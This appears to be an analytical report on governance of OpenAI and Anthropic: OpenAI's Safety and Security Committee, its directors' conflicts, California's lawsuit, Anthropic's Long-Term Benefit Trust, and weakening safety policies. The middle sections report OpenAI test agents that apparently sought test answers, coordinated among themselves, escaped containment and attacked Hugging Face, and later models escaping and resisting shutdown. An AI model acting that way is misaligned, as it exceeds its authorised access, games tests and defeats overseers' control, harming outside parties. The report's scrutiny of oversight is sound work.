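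Two formal requests could come from either a strong committee or a weak one. If executives expect the SSC to reject a poorly tested model, they will test it properly before asking for approval, and the committee will seldom need to object. But a committee that asks only for delays executives can easily accept will also avoid conflict with them.

Telling these apart requires knowing what the Safety Advisory Group had recommended and what Altman had decided before each request. If both had approved the model and the SSC still held it back for a month, the nonprofit clearly made a difference. If the advisory group already wanted another week of testing, the SSC may only have supported a decision the company would have made anyway.

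### The directors and their other interests

In early September 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. This overlap creates less of a legal conflict on safety than on other matters, because the company's directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety questions. In practice, though, the directors would have to overrule themselves. Someone who has approved a launch schedule as a director of the company is unlikely to see it as reckless when she sits with the same people on the Foundation's board.

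Six of the ten also had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, according to Not For Private Gain. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. Adam D'Angelo's company Quora is a major customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run Nubank and BNY, financial companies that also buy from OpenAI. Adebayo Ogunlesi's investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres. Altman has invested in several of OpenAI's partners and suppliers.

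*OpenAI Report Card*, by another group of campaigners, points to a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with the chipmaker Cerebras about two months after the restructuring. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all held shares in Cerebras. The campaigners say Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI total more than $2 billion. A House committee is investigating, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public.

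Only some of these interests clearly favour speed. A director with shares in a chip supplier has a personal reason to favour it, because the supplier earns more when OpenAI trains larger models sooner. The ban on paying out profits doesn't cover such gains, as with the owners of converted colleges. A bank's chief executive has mixed interests, since she may want better models for her staff but would also fear a model that helps criminals attack banks. None of the campaigners' evidence shows that a director voted against caution to protect an investment.

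### Staff for grants but not for oversight

The SSC's members are part-time directors, and the Foundation has no known employees who help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mostly to run its grant programmes, and had no chief executive when Not For Private Gain reported in September. Its home page lists three programmes, on life sciences, AI resilience and civil society, and describes no work on overseeing the company.

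The agreements require the company to give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. OpenAI has not published the contract covering this help, so the SSC may have support that outsiders don't know about. But if the SSC relies on borrowed company employees, those employees will eventually return to managers whose work they have criticised.

Taylor's testimony at the trial strengthened the campaigners' doubts. A lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had its own staff for AI safety research. Taylor replied that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". In October 2025, Taylor had written that the nonprofit "remains in control" and that OpenAI had the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry.

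The two descriptions are compatible if control means appointing directors and reviewing the most important decisions. Taylor was also answering a question about research, which a supervisory committee doesn't need to do itself, though it does need people who can check the company's research. If the nonprofit's chair thinks of it mainly as a grant-making charity, he may see little need to hire them.

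### Paul Christiano's appointment

OpenAI met the condition for a second nonprofit-only director on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, when Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the SSC. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum and suggests that OpenAI wanted good publicity after a summer of safety failures. It correctly notes that two directors out of 11 cannot outvote the other nine, but on a small committee, one member who understands the technical evidence can change what the other members ask about.

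In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% over three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He said his appointment was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that the other members of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) were taking the problem seriously.

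In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, adding him raises b, which measures how much a decision-maker minds putting others at risk, and leaves the rules unchanged. If OpenAI became more careful soon afterwards, that would suggest that the people on the committee matter more than its formal powers. But the company was already under heavy pressure to change when he arrived, so it would be hard to tell how much of the difference was due to him.

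Christiano also wrote that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can verify little of what the SSC does, because it meets in private and nobody publishes its decisions.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, so it had switched off some of their usual safeguards. The agents appear to have been looking for the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

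The table shows who knew about the problem at each stage. It relies mainly on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the 27 June entry comes from Not For Private Gain.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the cyber tests, but advised that they need not stop them | The responders |
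| 4–8 July | The agents' activity caused an outage; OpenAI opened a security incident, made repairs and resumed testing | Security leaders, who did not grasp that agents had been communicating |
| From 11 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's servers | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack | The public, but not who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A security alert led OpenAI to investigate and connect its agents to the attack | OpenAI |
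| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its role | The public |

OpenAI had at least three chances to stop before the attack. It missed them partly because the team that saw the messages in May did not convey their significance to the people handling the outage in July. If the company's security leaders lacked this information, the SSC probably lacked it too. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes or involved it in the decision to resume testing.

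After the attack, the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had a clearer role. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said that the SSC was overseeing the investigation and that the company was "regularly briefing" it on new restrictions and how they affected research. OpenAI also promised to take the completed findings to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. But there is no public account of anything the SSC ordered.

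OpenAI's response to the incident was fairly open. It locked away the main model involved, brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and let the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour and publish their findings. On 26 August it published a full technical report. A company that cared only about its reputation would have preferred to disclose less, although Hugging Face's disclosure had already made silence difficult. It is not known whether the SSC pressed for any of this.

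The incident exposed a weakness in relying on a veto over releases. The model that drove the attack was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it would never have come before the SSC for a final review. An AI agent that can break into other companies' systems during testing can harm outsiders before there is a release to halt. To prevent that, the SSC would have to supervise training and testing, which is hard for part-time directors without staff.

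Nonprofit control did not prevent the incident, which fell within the narrow area where the nonprofit had kept its strongest powers. But that control did not cause this kind of accident, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed or faced reports of models breaking into outside systems during tests.

### Who ordered the pauses?

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out a "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks in Astra, a model it planned to release. OpenAI's safety framework committed the company to pause development when a model reached that level.

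Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, models practise tasks and receive rewards. Many research tasks involving Astra remained on hold until they could meet a stricter security standard, and the company did not restart its largest training run until 28 August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

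OpenAI's announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), does not name who ordered the pause. It describes what "we" decided and mentions neither the SSC nor the board. Management probably made the decision under its own framework. If the SSC had ordered the pause, OpenAI would have had good reason to say so, since critics were asking whether the nonprofit had any influence.

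OpenAI said the pause came at great cost and delayed its research, and it estimated that its new monitoring system uses about 20% as much computing power as the model use it checks. But an ordinary company would also have wanted to fix some of these problems. The agents had gained control of part of OpenAI's own research systems, where they could read hundreds of stored passwords and other credentials. Better security therefore protected shareholders as well as the public. The nonprofit's influence would be easier to see if only outsiders had benefited from the pause.

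A second pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to another research model that had escaped from a restricted environment, and reports that the mechanism for stopping the model failed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later described the company's new safeguards. Training of its most advanced models now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. If the SSC takes part in the earlier review, it could catch some dangers that a veto over releases would miss.

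During the second pause, OpenAI also scrapped the release of a new Astra model, saying it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the limits of what users had authorised (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). OpenAI has not revealed who made the decision. If the SSC overruled Altman, this would be the clearest case of nonprofit control at any frontier developer. If Altman made the decision himself, the company showed caution without needing the nonprofit.

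The timing of the second pause doesn't show what caused it. Christiano had joined the SSC 11 days before it began, but California had also announced an investigation that month, and the company had just discovered that it could not reliably stop one of its own models. Any of these could have made executives more careful.

### What California did next

When the restructuring closed, California Attorney General Rob Bonta promised that, because of the state's conditions, "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). On 16 November 2026, he sued both the company and the Foundation over the Hugging Face attack.

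California Attorney General Bonta alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, misled the public about its safeguards and repeatedly put growth ahead of safety. No court has yet ruled on these claims. To show how serious the danger is, he quotes a warning about losing control of AI and attributes it to current and former OpenAI employees. The words match a sentence in Christiano's statement, so the state is using a Foundation director's warning in a case against the Foundation.

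The state and OpenAI also give different accounts of how the company discovered the attack. OpenAI wrote in July that its security team found the unusual activity internally. California's Attorney General alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it. Both accounts could be partly true, because OpenAI's timeline puts OpenAI's alert three days after Hugging Face publicly announced the attack.

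Bonta is suing under California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which also apply to developers without a nonprofit, so he could probably have brought a similar case against Google or Meta. He did not rely mainly on OpenAI's duties as a charity, which may mean that those duties are hard to enforce. To prove a breach of the duty to consider only the mission, for example, he would need evidence of what directors were thinking. He may also be saving such claims for later.

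The conditions don't seem to have given the state the information it wanted. They entitle its officials to regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders, but Bonta still had to serve a subpoena on 30 September, and he alleges that the company replied with little more than public material and redacted messages. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If both figures count the same kind of event, about two-thirds remained private. This is evidence against the theory that a nonprofit-controlled developer will disclose incidents outsiders would not otherwise discover.

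The state is asking for $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court found 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently, though. Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits it made from the alleged violations. An order to change how it tests models could cost it much more than the penalties.

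### Has OpenAI kept to the 2025 conditions?

Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of the conditions in September 2026. It rated five as met and presumed another eight were met because it had found no sign of a breach. The table shows its ratings for the conditions that most directly concern oversight.

| Condition | Campaigners' rating | Evidence or later events |
|---|---|---|
| SSC can require safeguards and halt releases | Compliant | Kolter's testimony about delays |
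| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Potentially noncompliant | The Hugging Face attack and other incidents |
| Company provides the staff and resources the nonprofit needs | Potentially noncompliant | No known oversight staff |
| Most of the company's directors are independent | Potentially noncompliant | Directors' business ties |
| A second director serves only on the nonprofit's board | Not yet due | Christiano joined on 9 September |
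| Leaders meet the attorneys general regularly | Presumed compliant | No public details |
| Company publishes an annual report on its mission | Not yet due | No sign of a report by early December |

The campaigners' weakest argument concerns the duty to consider only the mission. That duty binds the directors, but employees decided to continue the tests in June and July. A director who cares only about the mission can also fail to notice a problem. The campaigners' complaint about staff is stronger, because the attack showed how much the SSC would need to know to prevent another one.

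The annual report could answer several of these questions. The condition requires the company to show the public at least once a year how it is advancing its mission, and Not For Private Gain expected the first report around the end of October 2026. The campaigners want the report to explain when the SSC has delayed a model, what staff the committee has, and what it knew about the escapes before the Hugging Face attack. They also want confirmation that the committee's contractual powers will survive if OpenAI goes public, which its finance chief expects in 2027 or sooner.

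## Anthropic's trust and its power over the board

Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) cannot halt a release themselves, but they elect most of Anthropic's directors, who can halt one. How much this power protects the public depends on how fast the trustees could act and whether Anthropic's founders and employees could overrule them.

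### A trust with a purpose but no beneficiaries

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, gives the fullest account of the original design. It is a friendly one, since they drafted the arrangement in 2023 as Anthropic's outside lawyers. Most trusts hold property for particular people, such as a donor's grandchildren. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a purpose trust, which Delaware law allows to pursue a goal instead. Its goal matches the company's, which is to develop advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity while also earning profits and considering the people affected.

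A trust without beneficiaries has nobody who would naturally sue if the trustees neglected their duty. The trust's designers gave the right to sue to Anthropic and to groups of stockholders who have owned enough of the company for long enough, but not to the people the trust is meant to help. A stockholder who sues is more likely to complain that the trustees were too cautious than that they were not cautious enough.

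Anthropic chose the first trustees, who have since chosen their own successors. The trust has five seats, with one-year terms that trustees can renew. Before appointing anyone, the trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They can request any information or resources reasonably suited to their purpose, but Anthropic may refuse to protect customers' confidential information, or when the effort would clearly outweigh the benefit.

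The trust's power comes from its Class T stock, which at first let it elect one of five directors. That number was due to rise as time passed or the company raised more money. In 2023 Anthropic promised that the trust would elect a majority within four years. According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to elect four of seven directors since February 2026.

Morley and colleagues call the trust "a kind of modest experiment", and they left ways to change it. The trustees and stockholders can amend it together. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also amend it without the trustees' consent, which the designers describe as a failsafe to protect stockholders. The required supermajority grows over time because the founders wanted the commitment to become stronger as the technology became more powerful.

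### What the public offering changed

In November 2026 Anthropic and some existing shareholders sold 1.127 billion shares to the public at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic 2026). Seven technology companies, most of them Anthropic suppliers, bought another $26.0 billion of non-voting stock. The company now has five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on | Share of profits |
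|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders, employees and other investors | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes between them | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The LTBT (one share) | Four of the seven directors | No |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders (one share) | General matters, including the other three directors, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
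| E | Employees other than the founders | A few limited matters | No |

The founders gained more from these changes than the trust did. Before the offering, outside investors holding preferred stock elected one of the three directors the trust did not choose, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the forum writer loops (2026). The founders' Class F share now dominates the vote for all three. The trust kept its four seats, but Zinner notes that one of them requires an additional approval.

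The founders can use this power only if most of them agree on how to cast the Class F votes. Otherwise, as Lichtenberg explains, those votes follow the Class A vote. For example, if the founders split evenly over a shareholder proposal to weaken the company's safety purpose, the Class A holders would decide the result, and many of them bought their shares only to make money.

Each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth around $20 billion at the offering price, and has pledged to give away 80% of that. If a delayed model lowered the share price by 5%, a founder would lose about $1 billion on paper, or $200 million counting only the part she plans to keep. The pledge weakens her personal reason to hurry, although she may also mind losing money she planned to give to good causes.

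Before the offering, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described employees' Class E stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. If Mowshowitz is right, it also lets employees join the founders in overruling the trust. Rijo found in the company's filings that employees lose the stock if they leave for a competitor and that it pays nothing. But many holders also own ordinary shares, so a dispute over a profitable model might go to voters who would gain from its release.

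Outside investors would find it harder to get rid of the trust. In September 2026, Anthropic's certificate of incorporation gave stockholders no way to override the trust, and loops inferred that any such power must be in the trust agreement. If the designers' failsafe still applies and the Class F share counts towards it, the founders can block its use, because everyone else together has only 49.9% of the votes. The founders could not use the failsafe alone either. If the threshold were 75%, for example, they would also need about half of the Class A votes. The trust is therefore fairly safe from shareholders while the founders support it, but much less safe if they turn against it.

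### If the trustees wanted to stop a release

Suppose Anthropic plans to release a model in three weeks. Its testers think the model might help someone attack a power grid, but management considers the safeguards good enough. The trustees disagree. The times in the table are rough guesses.

| What could happen | Who could prevent it | Likely time |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees ask for more information | Management, on the permitted grounds | Days |
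| Trustees advise management to wait | Management | Days |
| The board orders a halt | One of the trust's four directors, by siding with the other three | Days, if the board meets at once |
| Trustees replace directors who refused | Other trustees, or whoever must approve the seat with the extra condition | Weeks or months |
| The board dismisses executives who disobey it | Directors who lose their nerve, perhaps because staff threaten to leave | Days, with an uncertain outcome |

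Management can ignore advice from the trustees. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026), Anthropic's prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Anthropic must give the trust advance notice of some actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but ordinary releases are not listed among them. A Wall Street Journal article published in German by Bilanz, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to block important decisions. That may refer to changes to the trust's own rights, since some of those changes need its consent.

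The board could order a halt within days. But if the founders' three directors want to release the model, all four of the trust's directors have to vote against it to stop the release. The trust's directors don't have to do what the trustees ask, and the law requires them to balance safety against returns to stockholders. A director could honestly decide that the risk is small and that the lost revenue would be large.

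If one of the four refuses, the trustees can remove her, but that alone would leave the vote tied at three to three. Under the charter in force before the offering, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If the new charter keeps that rule, the trustees would lose. Removing two directors would leave them with two votes against three. They therefore need replacements who are willing to start at once and vote for a halt, and who can learn enough about the model to defend that vote.

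The founders can't use their general votes to remove the trust's directors. They could try to overrule the trust with the employees' help, though a shareholder vote would normally take weeks, and the halt would presumably stand in the meantime. They could also threaten to leave, as Altman's supporters did in 2023. Most of Anthropic's employees would lose money if the founders left, and the founders are probably more important to Anthropic than Altman was to OpenAI, because they include several of its leading researchers.

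So the trustees could stop this release in time only if they had already elected four directors who agreed with them. Otherwise the model would probably be on sale before they could change the board. They might still influence management without a board vote, because a chief executive who expects four directors to object has good reason to delay the model.

### Four directors, for a few weeks

The trust has used its power to appoint directors, though slowly. In October 2026 the directors it had appointed were Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft; and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis. Loops inferred by elimination that the trust had chosen Liddell, because the company's announcement did not mention it.

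Narasimhan joined on 14 April 2026, which gave the trust four of the seven directors. Jay Kreps, another of those four, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October. Directors chosen by the trust had therefore held a majority for less than seven weeks. While the seat was empty, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have broken any tie between the trust's three directors and the other three.

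The trustees could have appointed someone for a short period while they looked for a permanent director. A few months is not unusual for such a search, and a hurried choice could do harm for years, but the trustees' whole claim to control depended on that one seat, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

The trustees also have an advisory role. Anthropic consults them about changes to its safety framework and, before releasing a model, gives them its reports on the model's dangerous abilities and safeguards, so they can object before a decision is final. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, the same month that the trust gained the right to elect most of the board. It is not public whether the trustees objected.

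Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust. The company plans to publish such a report every year, so the trustees have a regular opportunity to criticise it in public. The threat of public criticism could be more useful than the threat of replacing directors, because a trustee can speak out within a day and without anyone else's agreement. But public criticism would be hard to take back, and managers might be less open with a trustee who used it often.

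### The decision to hold back Mythos

Anthropic's best-known act of caution is its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was so much better than its predecessors at attacking computer systems that Anthropic did not put it on general sale. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool.

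The danger seems to have been real. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, although it was less clear that it was better at finding them.

The restriction lasted about two months. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. During those two months, Anthropic gave up sales to everyone outside the programme and risked a rival releasing an equally good model to all its customers.

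The cost of holding the model back is hard to find in the company's accounts. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and $33.2 billion over the first nine months. Mowshowitz puts the growth between the second and third quarters at 45%. These figures imply revenue of roughly $4.5 billion in the first quarter and nearly $12 billion in the second, so sales more than doubled in the quarter when the company was withholding the model. They might have grown even faster without the restriction, but Anthropic was clearly not sacrificing its business. In late May, investors valued it at $965 billion.

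The restriction had commercial benefits too. The warning advertised the model, and the programme gave access to organisations that might later become large customers. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone in April. A serious attack using Claude would have hurt the company as well as the victims.

The decision may still have been sincere. It gave the organisations that received the model, and the people who rely on their software, time to protect themselves. Anthropic reports that defenders using its Claude models found more than 33,000 serious security flaws, though it doesn't say how many of those finds depended on Mythos. But a purely commercial company with the same model might well have restricted it too, so the case is weaker evidence about the effect of Anthropic's structure than it first seems.

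The trustees reportedly encouraged the restriction. There is no sign that management wanted a general release and had to give way. In a letter published with the prospectus, the founders cite the decision as an example of their willingness to move more slowly for safety, even at a competitive disadvantage. If they already favoured the restriction, the trust's support may have made it easier to defend to investors, but Anthropic would probably have withheld the model from general release anyway.

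Mowshowitz thinks the rest of the prospectus, unlike the founders' letter, plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Prospectuses tend to do this because investors can sue over promises a company fails to keep. That willingness will be easier to judge when Anthropic faces a choice like the one over Mythos with a rival close behind and shareholders who expect higher revenue every quarter.

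### Are these the right trustees?

For three years, outsiders could not read the agreement that governs the trust. Loops complained in early October 2026 that it might contain conditions on whom the trustees could appoint, and Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed on 22 October. Four days later, Anthropic included the trust and founder agreements in its stock market filing, Rijo reports. The objection to secrecy is therefore out of date, but Anthropic deserves little credit for publishing the agreements only when it came to sell shares, because a voluntary promise to the public is worth more if the public can read it.

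The trustees' backgrounds are a more lasting concern. In its prospectus, Anthropic lists AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have. The four trustees in November 2026 were:

- Neil Buddy Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve
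- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who also advises the US government on defence and technology.

None of the trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz says the LTBT looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. OpenAI's committee includes Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, who have both worked on AI safety for years.

Anthropic defends the choice of trustees by pointing to their judgement and independence. When Stubbs joined in October, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, praised his record of following evidence against the prevailing view in his field (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Anthropic presented Bernanke as someone who had led a powerful institution through a crisis. These qualities are useful in people who choose directors, and a trustee can see that an executive is avoiding a question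 without understanding neural networks.

The trustees' experience is less useful for deciding whether a particular model is safe. Suppose management reports that a model failed a test of its ability to design a virus. A specialist might ask whether the testers had trained the model to try as hard as it could, but a former central banker probably wouldn't think to ask. The trustees can seek outside help, but only if they notice that they need it. The directors they have chosen are not AI safety specialists either, though Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, and drug companies routinely wait for safety trials before selling a product.

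The trust is also not fully independent of the company. Morley and colleagues say they wanted to balance independence with a close working relationship, so the trustees consult the chief executive about new members. Trustees who never spoke to management would know too little to be useful. But people who have to work together tend to avoid appointing someone the other side dislikes, and an AI company's managers are most likely to dislike an expert who wants the company to slow down.

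In August 2026 the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. There's no evidence that he had been lenient with the company, and someone who knows the trust well might defend it from within Anthropic. But a trustee who hopes for a senior job there has a reason not to oppose its managers, even if she owns no shares. The trust could reduce this conflict of interest by requiring trustees to wait a few years before working for the company.

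## Whether safety commitments weaken over time

Mission drift occurs when an organisation's conduct or commitments gradually move away from its stated purpose. Outsiders can look for it in changes to an AI developer's mission statement, safety framework and safety teams. The most telling sign is that the company drops a promise just as keeping it would start to require a sacrifice. If legal form protects a company's purpose, OpenAI and Anthropic should have drifted less than Google DeepMind and Meta.

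### Telling drift from a sensible revision

A developer should sometimes loosen its own rules, because its staff wrote them before knowing what the models would be like. In 2024 Anthropic finished a set of safety tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that the extra days allowed better tests, and that it then extended the deadline to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The longer deadline weakened the commitment, but it is hardly evidence that the company had changed its purpose.

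One test is to ask whether the developer would have made the same change if keeping the promise had required no sacrifice. Outsiders can't observe the answer, but timing is a good clue. The sacrifice is probably the reason if a company loosens a rule weeks before it would restrict a model, but probably not if it does so years earlier. A company also has a better excuse if it cites something it has learned since making the promise than if it cites a problem it knew about from the start.

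However, a developer that has drifted can still be more careful than one that has not. For example, the first might have cut its promised delay for risky models from six months to three, while the second never promised any delay.

### OpenAI's mission statement and safety teams

In its tax form for 2022, OpenAI's nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its form for 2024, filed in November 2025, it described the mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A scholar of nonprofit accountability, writing in Claims Journal, interprets the change as a sign that OpenAI now puts profit above safety.

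The absence of "safely" from OpenAI's mission statement is weak evidence that its commitment to safety has declined. OpenAI's 2018 Charter already described the mission without that word, so the company had used two versions for years and kept one. The scholar's better argument is that boards are harder to hold to account for safety when their mission doesn't mention it. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety questions, and a director could more easily argue that a risky early release benefits humanity than that it does so safely.

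The other deleted phrase, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return," is more revealing because it had been untrue for about five years. By its own account, OpenAI had needed to show investors revenue since 2020, so its conduct changed well before its wording did. Not For Private Gain also points out that OpenAI sometimes misstates its mission as building AGI, when the mission is to make sure AGI benefits people, whoever builds it. A company that confuses the two is unlikely to keep its promise to stop competing and help a rival that reaches AGI first.

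OpenAI has also dissolved several safety teams. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) notes that the company dissolved its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, in mid-2024. It dissolved Rosie Campbell's team later that year and the mission alignment team by early 2026. These changes may not have reduced OpenAI's safety work, because the company could have moved the same people to other teams. Outsiders can't tell whether the work shrank, because OpenAI doesn't publish how many staff and how much computing power it gives to safety each year.

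### One framework for itself and another for the law

OpenAI's main safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, dates in its current version from April 2025. In May 2026 the company published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which promises less. Not For Private Gain compared the two:

| | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a "critical" danger level | OpenAI stops developing it further | No such promise |
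| Outside testers | OpenAI works with them | OpenAI "may" seek outside input |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges dangers and safeguards | No such role |
| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covered | Mostly not covered |

OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework is still in force. When OpenAI (2026) announced its new *Frontier Governance Framework*, it wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks and goes beyond what the law requires. The new framework, according to its own text, meets "baseline legal requirements" in California and the European Union.

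The difference is that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking the narrower document. This gives companies a reason to put fewer promises in the document the law covers. Anthropic has a separate compliance document too, so having separate documents seems to be a response to the law rather than to OpenAI's structure. It is not quite drift, since OpenAI withdrew nothing, but it leaves OpenAI free to change the more demanding promises when it likes. The nonprofit must approve in writing any change to the company's mission. The published conditions don't require the same approval for changes to the Preparedness Framework, though the nonprofit's safety committee could presumably object.

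In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its training because of Astra's skill at cyberattacks, as the older framework required, even though obeying the framework had become expensive. By the timing test, this is the best evidence from any frontier developer against safety commitments weakening over time. But OpenAI had just suffered the Hugging Face attack, so it had other reasons to stop.

OpenAI had not kept the framework up to date, either. It had promised to review it at least once a year and to update it before any model became critical. By September the framework was 17 months old and still had no safeguards for a critical model, so OpenAI had to work them out while the training was on hold. It has since promised an update. In November it introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough, along with the reviews before internal use and release. OpenAI's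 written commitments about models it uses internally were stronger at the end of 2026 than at the start.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic would pause if it couldn't put the safeguards in place in time. The company described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe without adequate protection.

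Anthropic's safety policy always included an exception that let the company loosen its rules. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces this exception through the policy's footnotes. In 2023, Anthropic could use it only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could use it whenever a rival had reached, or was about to reach, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the US government to act. Few people noticed this change, but it may have been the most important weakening of the policy, because a company in a close race can nearly always expect to have a less careful rival.

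Anthropic made a smaller change at a more suspicious time in May 2025, when it narrowed the list of thieves it had to protect its models against. That same month it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards, which include protection against model theft. The list had previously left out only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version left out all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. Rost objects that no outside body could require Anthropic to justify it.

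On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause altogether. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- Its tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, for instance, but a laboratory trial to check what that meant took so long that better models were out before it finished.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
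- A single company could not achieve the strongest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had judged that its highest standard for protecting a model from theft was not yet possible for anyone.

An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

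The problem with the tests seems to have been new, but Anthropic says it recognised in 2023 that it might be unable to achieve the later safeguards alone. It had hoped governments would step in by the time those safeguards were needed. So it made a promise that it expected to be able to keep only with help, and withdrew it when the help didn't come. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite of the policy, stresses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always been free to revise it, but concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company had bound itself. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

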